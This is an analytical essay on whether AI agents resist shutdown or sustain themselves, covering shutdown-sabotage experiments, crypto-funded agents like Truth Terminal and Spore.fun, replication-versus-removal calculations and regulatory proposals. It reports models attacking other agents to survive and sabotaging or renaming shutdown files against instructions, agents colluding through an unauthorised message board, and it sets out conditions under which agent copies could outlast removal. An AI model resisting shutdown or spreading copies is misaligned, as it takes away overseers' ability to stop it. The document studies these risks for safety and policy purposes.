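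In the harshest version, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy instead. The researchers concluded that training on human writing gives models habits of reasoning that favour survival.

Adding a sentence that told the agents they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its aggression may reflect a real survival instinct rather than game-playing. But a robust instinct should not depend on a sentence that doesn't change the danger. All the reported rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials in each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked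 in five trials without the extra sentence and in one with it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

The researchers also ordered agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisoned area, after warning them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed on both routes. The abstract describes the drop as agents abandoning tasks to avoid death, but a dead agent can't bring back treasure, so turning back might also have served the task. The models that always obeyed got only about half as far on the poisoned route as on the safe one, so obeying may not have completed the task either.

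### Resistance that nobody asked for

The longest-running dispute concerns an experiment by the AI safety group Palisade Research. In 2025 the group reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Partway through, the model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the mechanism, sometimes even after Palisade had instructed it to let the shutdown happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models did the same less often.

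*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a short study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. A user who sets maths problems and also announces a shutdown has given two conflicting instructions. The team rebuilt the test and ran Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions.

| What the team told the model | Went straight on to the shutdown |
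|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Shut down only after handing in the answers | 100% |

The 7% in the top row makes Gemini look more resistant to shutdown than it was. The team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including saving results or handing in answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. But some failures in the second version were more serious, because Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown file or remove the permission that let it run, even though the team had told it to comply.

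The team based its explanation on Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply with the advance warning, that reasoning included a need to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The resistance stopped once the instructions clearly stated which order took priority, and the same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. The team concluded that the original result pointed to accidents caused by unclear instructions rather than to models with their own agenda.

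Palisade had meanwhile found in its own follow-up that clearer instructions did not eliminate the resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. Both groups found that models are very sensitive to how the order is phrased. Google DeepMind accepts that either set of results is consistent with a mild preference for survival, but considers the test too noisy to measure one.

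A perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model resists in none of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that shut down a million agents a year would see about 3,000 resist. The team doesn't claim its instructions would work in other settings, and says resistance might return if someone changed the test.

One reader of the study objected that the team was answering the wrong question. The reader said the worry had always been that models would work out that staying on helps with almost any task, not that they have a primitive wish to live, and that the models had done this in the experiment. On this view, the results with clearer wording show only that current models give more weight to explicit instructions than to this reasoning. The reader expected that balance to shift as companies train models on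 longer tasks, and doubted that developers could foresee every harmful shortcut and forbid it in a prompt.

A member of the team replied that a model might avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, or because training had given the model a habit of preserving itself in every situation. The team member thought that concern for the current task, together with a readiness to follow instructions, explained all the results, and no longer counted the experiment as evidence of a general habit. The reader answered that reasoning from the current task was precisely what makes survival useful for so many goals.

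The reader seems right that this is ordinary instrumental self-preservation. In the last version of the test, the models shut down without trouble after handing in their answers. That result counts against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, but it also fits Omohundro's argument, because a chess robot with no games left to play has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off. The team has the stronger case on what to do now, because clear instructions solved the problem in the models it tested.

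This dispute matters a great deal to a company running ordinary agents, because people often give unclear or conflicting instructions without noticing. It matters much less to an operator who wants an agent to survive, because that operator could remove the ambiguity by telling the agent that staying on comes before every other instruction. Google DeepMind did not test this, but its results give little reason to expect that models would follow a clear order of priority only when it favours shutdown.

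### Refusals removed and survival ordered

None of these experiments took a safety-trained model, removed its refusals, ordered it to survive and then tried to turn it off. Bengio's argument depends on that combination, so the evidence for his argument has to come from studies that each cover only part of the combination.

The Base models in Hoscilowicz's study are the nearest substitute for models with their guardrails removed. They had no safety training and refused none of the encouraging instructions, yet they proposed evading control less often than most of the safety-trained models did. But Base models are also poor at following instructions, so this result may not apply to a model whose refusals someone has removed by fine-tuning, which usually keeps that ability. Such a model might follow instructions as well as the Instruct version and refuse as rarely as the Base version, which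 would make it more dangerous than either.

Researchers could test this directly in a sealed simulation. They would give four groups of agents the same work, then try to shut them down. Two groups would have their refusals intact and two would have them removed, and one group of each kind would be ordered to survive. Comparing agents with and without the order would help decide between LeCun and the critics who worry more about accidental self-preservation. Comparing agents with and without refusals would show how much safety training protects against such an order.

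A conversation in which an "uncensored" model writes that it wants to live can't replace a test of whether an agent with access to files and servers uses them to keep running when someone tries to stop it. People have written many stories about machines that want to live, and a model can continue one on request.

The models that look safest are the hardest to judge from existing results. In SurvivalBench, most models with low rates of harmful choices got them largely by refusing to choose, and Lu and colleagues say it remains uncertain what those models would do if they had to decide. GPT-oss-120B refused 99.6% of the cases. Because its weights are public, someone could train a copy to stop refusing, and the original's near-zero rate of harmful choices doesn't show how that copy would choose.

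## Whether a self-sustaining AI could be built and keep running

An agent ordered to survive still needs a computer to run on and someone to pay for it. If its operator loses interest or goes to prison, the agent will normally stop once the server bill goes unpaid. A self-sustaining agent would instead earn money and buy its own computing power. People have been trying to build such agents since 2024, and parts of the idea work. But in the attempts with the best records, people still provided the money, servers or protection that kept them going.

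These projects use cryptocurrency because banks check their customers' identities, and an AI agent has no legal identity. Any person or program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating control of a wallet as independence. An agent may be good at deciding what to do and still run on a server that an administrator can turn off, and having a wallet neither improves its decisions nor prevents the shutdown.

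### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot, made by the performance artist Andy Ayrey, that posts jokes and religious pronouncements on the social network X. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey fine-tuned a freely downloadable Llama model through conversations with a modified Claude Opus and gave it "limited autonomy" to post. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, quotes Ayrey as saying that the chatbot claims to be sentient but has also claimed to be a forest and a god.

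The investor Marc Andreessen said he gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin in the summer of 2024, with no conditions, according to Telegrafi's translated BBC report, *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies*. A meme coin called GOAT then grew up around its posts. Meme coins are cryptocurrencies whose price depends almost entirely on how much attention they get. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) puts the peak value of all GOAT coins at $1 billion in December 2024.

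Much of what people said about the chatbot's wealth was exaggerated. The Daily Dot reported on a popular post that treated the AI as essentially worth $150 million, which was the value of the whole coin rather than the chatbot's share. Hu and Rong (2025) wrote in *Spore in the Wild* that the chatbot issued GOAT itself, whereas Hu and colleagues credit its fans and CIP credits traders. The cryptocurrency site CryptoRank states that people control the wallets of all such agents. Telegrafi cautions that many details of the story are hard to confirm.

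By early 2025 Ayrey had decided to set up a foundation to look after the chatbot's assets, with a council of people to guide it. He also privately sold its holdings of another meme coin, Fartcoin, on condition that the buyer hold them responsibly, according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*. Truth Terminal shows that an AI can attract a great deal of money, but people made the investments, held the assets and decided when to sell.

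### Spore.fun

Spore.fun went further by making each agent's existence depend on its income. Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala Network, a company that provides computing power through a decentralised network, launched it on 25 December 2024. Each agent issued its own meme coin, promoted it on X and was supposed to pay for its computing with the proceeds. If the total value of its coin reached $500,000, the agent could create "children" with slightly altered settings. If the coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to destroy itself.

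The agents ran in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Each agent's wallet keys and X password stayed inside, so in principle nobody could take its money or change its instructions.

Hu and Rong followed the project for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced its family through public blockchain records and interviewed two of the developers. Outsiders can check the blockchain records, but the developers supplied some of the data and most of what we know about events that happened out of public view.

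Agents launched coins, posted, and produced 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were gone, but the original agent was still running, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

Other people's software did much of the damage. Automated traders, or people using them, watched for new coins and bought up the supply at launch, leaving little for ordinary buyers. These "snipers" wiped out the first generation of launches. The developers wrote one fix, which annoyed legitimate users, and then another that tested the market before announcing a coin. Hostile users also discovered that the agents stored everything people said to them, and that they could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it often enough. One developer told Hu and colleagues that spam had led an agent to treat somebody else's token as its own.

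Two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, responded differently when a developer proposed adding features chosen by the community to their children. Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its bloodline, while Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the conversations stored in each agent's memory, not to any intention, although Adam's post sounds like a wish for independence.

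People could also stop the agents in several ways. X limits how often an account may post and can suspend automated accounts. The developers built in a kill switch that stopped any agent whose coin lost value for two weeks. Spore.fun's agents also needed human programmers to protect them from snipers, and they needed human speculators to pay their rent, although the project's slogan was that AI must be created only by AI.

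### Automaton

Conway Research released Automaton in February 2026. Its project page describes a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" that needs no human operator, and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to *Position*, a critical analysis by the safety group COAI Research, the software creates its own wallet, looks for paid work, edits its own code and can start child agents. Each child inherits three written laws: it must do no harm, it must earn its living honestly, and it may hide its reasoning from strangers.

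COAI Research doubts that these laws would hold. Deciding what counts as harm or honest work takes judgement, and an agent running out of money has a reason to judge in its own favour. The agent can't edit the file containing the laws, but the code that protects the file is part of a system that can rewrite almost everything else. COAI also argues that tying an agent's existence to its income encourages deception. Experiments on models under threat only partly support this claim. COAI concedes that current versions probably can't do serious harm.

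Its analysis gives no figures for what any automaton has earned. The number of registered agents wouldn't show whether automatons can sustain themselves either. Automatons register through a public system called ERC-8004, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of that system, found that most registered identities never become active agents. On the Ethereum blockchain, 53% of registered identities lacked even a link to a file describing the agent.

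The agents also depend on human support. The project's creator, who uses the name Sigil, announced on its page the purchase of more servers for Conway Cloud, the service that hosts the agents. Even if an agent pays for its own hosting, a person could shut the service down.

Two later papers suggest that the goal remained out of reach that spring. In April, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Self-Sovereign Agent* of the "current absence of fully self-sovereign agents", their term for self-sustaining ones. In May, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classified projects that combine AI and blockchains by how independent the agents are and how people establish trust in them. Agents that fund themselves were in one of the categories with the fewest projects.

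### Why people build them

Bengio expected people to build dangerous agents out of malice, carelessness or fascination. In *Trustless Autonomy*, the main reason people gave for building an agent that nobody controls was more businesslike, namely that other people would trust it. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 developers, founders and researchers with experience of such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks.

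Buyers of a new cryptocurrency worry that its founder will sell all their coins and disappear. One developer said the coins "won't be dumped" if an AI agent holds the keys. Another argued that investors can trust an agent with their money only if it runs in a sealed environment that nobody can tamper with. Some wanted an organisation's rules to outlast its founders, and one of them said that "people come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy". Others distrusted companies and governments in general.

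This matters for Bengio's argument because the people in these examples want to make a promise that they can't break later. They don't want to cause harm, or even care much whether an AI survives. An agent that its own maker can't stop is a by-product of that promise, though buyers may see this as its main appeal.

The same feature makes mistakes hard to correct. Language models invent facts and can be manipulated, and a sealed environment protects a faulty agent as well as a sound one. A kill switch would help, but buyers would again have to trust whoever held it. Some interviewees favoured compromises, such as human "counsellors" who can veto risky actions or a group whose members must agree before anyone freezes an agent. One developer said it was technically very difficult to prove that an agent had stopped for good.

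Hu and colleagues write that agents of this kind could run forever as long as they can pay, but the people they interviewed described more fragile systems. One pointed out that neither the AI models nor the logic connecting them run on the blockchain. Another said that most of today's agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services. The group interviewed was small and recruited partly through personal referrals, but people who build such agents have little reason to exaggerate how easily they fail.

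### What a self-sustaining agent would need

*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the most careful account of what is still missing. Qu and colleagues say such an agent must work without real-time supervision, get and spend the resources it needs, move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapt its behaviour when conditions change. They arrange these four properties into four levels.

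| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks while a sponsor pays | Ending the program or cancelling its accounts |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and cover its own costs | Shutting down the server or account it depends on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new copies on other machines | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
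| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Rewrite its own strategies and code to keep going | Removing copies while their tactics keep changing |

On this scale, Truth Terminal looks like a level 1 agent with generous sponsors. Spore.fun had some features of levels 2 and 3, though its makers could still shut down any agent. Conway Research claims that Automaton has level 4 abilities. Qu and colleagues consider Truth Terminal and Spore.fun limited because most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually a meme coin.

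The paper assumes the agent follows instructions and keeps whatever high-level goal its developer chose, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. It is therefore about survival goals that developers give to agents.

Who receives the copies' earnings also affects how people could stop them. A developer might let each copy keep its earnings, have the copies share one wallet, or collect a share of each copy's surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer could stop the copies by withdrawing the money, and police who caught the developer could do the same. Copies that pay the developer only a share of their surplus would keep enough money to continue running.

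### Could an agent pay its own way?

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue over some period must at least equal its costs:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

The paper cites figures that allow a rough test of whether an AI agent could earn enough to keep running. MiniMax, a developer of AI models, reported that one of its models could run for about $1 an hour in certain configurations, or about $168 for a full week. Separately, an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts reportedly earned about $200 within a week. An agent with that income and MiniMax's running cost would have a surplus of about $32 for the week.

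These figures are very weak evidence that agents can support themselves. The earnings come from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, and the running cost comes from a company that sells the model. The figures describe different systems, and the $168 may leave out tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. If those added 20% to the cost, the surplus would become a small loss. One good week is also weak evidence that the next will be good, since a blogging site might ban the agent or stop paying for that kind of writing.

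Even a real average surplus might not keep an agent running, because income varies. Suppose, using invented odds, that an agent gains $100 in 66% of weeks and loses $100 in the rest, which also averages $32 a week. If it starts with $100 in reserve, it has about a 52% chance of eventually running out of money. With $500 in reserve, the chance falls below 4%. An agent that only broke even on average would eventually run out whatever its starting reserve, although a large reserve could delay that for a very long time.

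A large enough gift could replace earnings for years. At $168 a week, Andreessen's $50,000 would keep an agent running for almost six years, and the original Spore.fun agent's wallet would last about 13 years if its contents kept their value. A wealthy enthusiast or a brief craze may therefore matter more to an agent's survival than its ability to earn money.

Qu and colleagues became more doubtful that agents could earn enough to support themselves as they revised their paper. In the version of 16 March 2026, they wrote that studies had found agents able to cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the version of 13 April, they dropped that claim, wrote that there was still little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and cited a test in which the agent Manus completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. That test dates from 2025 and newer models are much stronger, so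 the figure probably understates what agents can do now. It also measures whether the work was good enough, not whether an agent would make a profit after paying for its mistakes.

The paper's reply to sceptics is that an agent needn't be good at everything. It could find one profitable niche or run only when there is work. For instance, the blogging agent would have cost $40 instead of $168 if it had needed only 40 hours to write its 2,000 posts. This reply seems right, and falling prices will make it easier for an agent to cover its costs.

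Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent under pressure to earn money may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. They think safety training would make this less likely but would not rule it out. If an operator has removed a model's refusals, that protection is gone, so cheap removal of guardrails could give an agent more ways to pay for itself.

### Could copies appear faster than people remove them?

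An agent at level 3 can lose a server and keep running elsewhere. Qu and colleagues say that its lineage persists when new copies appear faster than people take them down, but they don't give figures for either rate.

Suppose each running copy makes 0.15 new copies a day on average, while people remove each copy at a rate of 0.10 a day, so that a typical copy lasts ten days. Copying is faster, so the condition holds. Now start with a single copy. Whatever happens to it first will be removal with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 0.4, or copying with probability 0.6. Let *q* be the chance that the whole line eventually dies out. If the copy makes another, there are two separate lines, and both have to die out, which has probability *q*². So:

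q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and for a process that grows on average the smaller one is correct. A line that starts from one copy therefore has a two-thirds chance of dying out even though it satisfies the condition. If there are ten starting copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is (2/3)^10, or about 2%.

| Copies at the start | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
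| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 2% |

Luck and quick action therefore matter most at the beginning. In this example, the expected number of copies doubles about every two weeks. If people could raise the removal rate from 0.10 to 0.15 a day, copies would last less than a week on average, and the line would be certain to die out eventually, however many copies it started with.

Spore.fun is a real case that can be crudely compared with the invented example, in which each copy makes an average of 1.5 others before someone removes it. Spore.fun's original agent had two children, the next generation averaged three each, the one after that about 0.7, and the one after that 0.25. A line shrinks once the average falls below one. But these averages come from very few agents, and many of the deaths followed from the project's own rule that unsuccessful agents must destroy themselves, which an operator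 who wanted agents to survive would leave out.

Copies also cost money, so the two conditions are connected. Suppose an agent earns the $32 weekly surplus from the earlier calculation and gives each new copy one week's running costs. It would need a little over five weeks to save for each copy, so it would make about 0.03 copies a day. People would be sure to eliminate the agents if they removed each one after an average of less than 37 days. To make 0.15 copies a day, each agent would have to earn about $344 a week instead of $200, and the market would have to absorb thousands more blog posts from every new copy. An agent that broke into other people's computers would avoid this limit because it wouldn't pay for the computers.

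The calculation treats every copy as an independent target, which probably makes the line look safer than it would be. All the copies might use the same model, payment service or way of making money, and one change could stop them all. If there were a 10% chance each month of an event that removed every copy, the line would have at most a 28% chance of lasting a year, however many copies it had. An agent at level 4 could reduce this danger by varying its copies and switching to new methods. But it could also damage itself, because agents that rewrite their own instructions often get worse at things they used to do well. According to Qu and colleagues, reliable self-modification is still an unsolved problem.

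### What models can already do

AISI has tested models on separate tasks that an AI would need to master to copy itself across the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. However, the tests were simplified, and AISI cautioned that models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Completing all the tasks in a row is also harder than passing most of them separately. An agent that managed each of four independent stages 60% of the time would get through all four only 13% of the time, although it could keep trying.

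The most relevant newer evidence comes from accidents. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a hacking test. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they were mostly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, and weren't trying to survive.

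The attack is still relevant to whether a self-sustaining agent could last. The agents coordinated in large numbers and got into someone else's computers, and both abilities would be useful to an operator who wanted free servers. In AISI's incident the same month, later agents reused what earlier ones had left online, which is a primitive way to preserve an agent's progress after it stops running. In both cases, however, a well-funded organisation was paying for the computing and could end the runs. Neither case shows that agents could find their own hardware, move to it and stay there for months while people looked for them.

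### Stopping one that is already running

The easiest way to stop an agent is to cut off something it can't replace. Even an agent that runs a downloaded model, and so has no developer account to close, needs hardware powerful enough for the model. It may also depend on a hosting company, a social network, an exchange that converts its coins into something it can use, and a registrar that keeps its web address working. These companies already have the technical means to cut the agent off, though whether the law should require them to is a separate question.

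Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread itself across companies and countries, so central control reduces the number of such agents but doesn't eliminate them. They add that a few could still do a lot of harm, as early computer viruses did. In claiming that an agent can spread this way, they assume it has already learned to find new suppliers faster than it loses old ones, which nobody has demonstrated. Such agents will eventually disappear if people can keep removing them faster than they copy themselves.

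METR examined that race in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) and found no decisive barriers that would keep rogue agents from growing into a very large population. Capable agents might earn money through fraud, buy chips despite having no legal identity, and hide them in so many places that the authorities would struggle to find them all. METR did not predict that this would happen and left open how important the threat would become. Its analysis concerned agents more competent than any that existed at the time. This suggests that rogue populations may have been prevented so far mainly by agents' lack of ability, and AISI's tests suggest that this protection is weakening.

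If removing copies one by one failed, people would need a way to act against all the copies at once. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three options: damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet worldwide, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. None is dependable. A pulse or shutdown strong enough to work would also disable hospitals, payments and communications, while copies on protected or disconnected machines might survive. Hunter programs would do less damage if they worked, but they too would have to spread through other people's computers, and somebody would have to be able to stop them afterwards.

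Current evidence also bears on some of Bengio's reasons why an AI might be hard to unplug, such as that it could go unnoticed, have many copies or have people who depend on it. AISI caught its July runs quickly, but it was watching its own test. A hosting company with thousands of paying customers has less reason to look closely at one of them. Spore.fun's copies all stopped running within months.

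People's dependence on AI agents has been a problem even when the agents have modest abilities. Everyone who holds an agent's coin loses money if the agent stops, and Ayrey had to look for a way to sell Truth Terminal's coins without crashing their price. A hosting company that wanted to shut down a popular agent might get complaints from thousands of investors long before the agent was capable enough to resist.

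## Rules on what may be built and released

Stopping an agent gets harder once people depend on it, so many proposals would apply earlier, limiting what people may build and which models they may publish. How well a rule works depends on whom it has to restrain. A large developer trains its own models, employs lawyers and has a reputation to protect. A careless start-up downloads somebody else's model, turns it into an agent and tells it to keep the company's service running whatever happens. A malicious downloader takes the same model, removes its refusals and orders it to survive. Rules restrain the large developer most easily, but Bengio's argument depends at least as much on the start-up and the downloader.

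### Forbidding the goal

The most direct rule would forbid people to build AI systems that pursue their own survival. In 2023 Bengio proposed a broader ban, writing that "banning powerful AI systems" with autonomy and agency would be a good start and suggesting GPT-4's abilities as the limit. He wanted both national laws and a treaty. He argued that rival powers would have a reason to sign because a rogue AI could endanger everyone. He compared this to the fear of nuclear war, which probably brought the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate.

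Such a ban would have done little harm when Auto-GPT had few practical uses. By 2026 companies were selling agents far stronger than GPT-4 for programming and office work, and the same ban would remove those products along with the dangerous ones. Bengio's narrower advice, to avoid designing survival instincts into AI systems, would be much easier to follow, because hardly any customer needs an agent that resists being turned off.

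Later proposals focus on particular behaviours. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines for AI systems. One was that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".

This wording works for an AI that escapes on its own initiative, but not for one that was assigned a survival goal. An operator who orders an agent to copy itself and rents a second server for it has given both explicit human approval and assistance. A usable rule would have to specify whose approval counts. The word "able" is also a problem, because an agent that can back up files and rent a server already has many of the skills it needs to copy itself. Taken literally, the red line could rule out many ordinary agents. A rule that forbids only the act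 of copying would be much easier to comply with, but nobody would break it until a copy existed.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The Call left the choice of lines to governments, though its organisers gave examples, including bans on unauthorised self-replication and on systems that people can't immediately terminate. The Beijing scientists had already asked for agreements with ways to enforce the red lines. The Call added a deadline, but it also left whoever writes the treaty to work out how enforcement would work.

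Breaches would be easiest to detect at large developers, where inspectors could read system prompts, run simulated shutdowns and talk to employees. Even there, they could miss a goal trained into the weights, since Ye and colleagues' experiment suggests that reading the training data would not reliably reveal it. A five-person start-up is unlikely to see an inspector until something goes wrong. A malicious user who runs a downloaded model on a private machine can order it to ensure its own survival and delete the order immediately afterwards.

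A ban might still be worth having, because some people who build survival-seeking agents do it in public. Spore.fun and Conway Research both advertised agents that had to earn money or cease to exist, and a regulator could have learned this from their websites. Founders who want investors and customers would probably obey a clear prohibition. If someone hid what they were doing, the ban would mostly allow prosecution afterwards, as laws against computer viruses do.

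### Control by whom?

China's official guidance addresses loss of control over AI more explicitly than most countries' guidance does. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 already covered the possibility that a future AI could obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

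The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a third version in September 2026. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle and calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It mentions reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop, and classes this as unexpected behaviour. It acknowledges that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find their safety rules hard to audit.

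On open models, the Chinese guidance relies largely on shared responsibility. According to Tse and colleagues, it asks developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, warn users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. Such a warning might lead a conscientious start-up to change its plans, but a malicious downloader would ignore it. Tse and colleagues also note that the original restrictions on use are often missing from modified copies of a model that people upload, so someone who downloads such a copy may never see the warning.

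The Standard's version of the same article reports that a policy from May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Users are to keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

These rules have the same difficulty as the Beijing red line. An agent that resists a hosting company's attempt to stop it because its operator told it to is still under human control, at least until the operator wants it to stop and it won't. A rule that users must make the final decision would even favor the operator over the hosting company. To cover an assigned survival goal, the rule would need to give someone other than the operator the right to stop the agent, and would need to forbid operators from building agents that resist.

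### Deciding which weights to publish

Since a regulator can't watch every private computer, another approach is to keep dangerous models off those computers. Bengio's FAQ lists licensing, audits, reporting duties and tests of dangerous abilities among the general measures governments could prepare before superhuman AI exists. He would not let everyone develop or use such systems, which he compares to planes, guns and nuclear technology.

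Many large developers set limits for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies and notes that such policies use capability thresholds, such as one for autonomous replication. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add protection before going further. Testing methods matter a great deal when the company plans to publish the model's weights.

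Suppose a company has promised not to publish any model that completes more than half of a set of self-replication tasks. Its new model completes only 10% of them, largely because it refuses the rest. After someone removes the refusals, it completes 60%. The model therefore passes only if the company tests it as shipped, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the modified version. They would also set a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones.

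Their framework sorts models into zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after someone removes the model's guardrails, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, offers it only through an interface or gives access to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends release. The framework does not list loss of control among the risks that open release is expected to worsen, but it takes its red lines from an earlier framework that includes loss of control. A developer who followed it would therefore still withhold a model that crossed one of those lines.

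The zones depend on circumstances as well as on the model. A country with good computer security can tolerate a stronger open model than a country without it, and the same model could become safer to publish as defences improve. But a series of releases that each add a little risk can together create a large one. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the total risk from time to time, since comparing each model only with the last one would miss this buildup.

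The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* also proposes tiered release, with open weights only where there is credible evidence that people can mitigate the risks. Current safety training is so easy to remove that it can hardly provide that evidence. For the strongest models, the evidence would usually have to show that the model isn't dangerous even without that training.

Of the rules discussed so far, only a release rule restrains malicious downloaders without having to find them. It does this by stopping large developers from releasing dangerous models for download. Start-ups can still rent a model whose developer monitors how customers use it. But the rule can't recall models that are already public, and every capable developer has to comply. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, so a single company in a country without the rule could undo it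 by releasing a dangerous model.

The rule also fails if a thief gets the weights. Bengio helped to draft the section of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that covers such theft. In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, he explained during the drafting that the group had asked developers to meet level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research institute. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels 4 and 5 are meant for state operations. He called level 3 a compromise because the higher levels would need research that nobody had yet done, which he wanted governments to pay for. He also counted the AI itself as a possible insider, since it might try to copy its own weights out.

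The finished Code's security commitment ends for a model once its developer publishes the weights. It also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. This is logical, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. It also means that when a more capable open model is released, the commitment no longer covers any closed model less capable than that one.

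### California's attempt to make developers answer for later changes

California nearly adopted a different solution in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe. The derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

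The bill thus made the original developer responsible for guarding against cheap modifications. A person who spent a few hundred dollars to strip a covered model's refusals would not have legally become its developer, and the company that published the model would have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. There is some logic to this, since the company is the last party able to prevent the modification. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but only the copies they controlled, because no law can enable a developer to shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

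Many supporters of open models opposed the bill because they feared it would make publishing strong models too risky. They had a point, since there was no known way to make refusals durable and reasonable care for a dangerous model might have meant keeping its weights private. People who think such models should stay private would say that was the bill's purpose.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their cost and size, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". His objection is right about the start-up, which might build something harmful well below the limits. But it doesn't address who should be responsible when someone cheaply removes a large model's guardrails, a question that remained unsettled in 2026, according to Tse and colleagues.

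### The European Union's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act, which is in force, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model or has it developed and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. Even if the model's weights are public, its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

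The European Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks. The Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show they comply, defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists self-replication and resistance to goal changes among the possible sources. A large developer that found shutdown resistance in its tests would therefore have to assess and address it.

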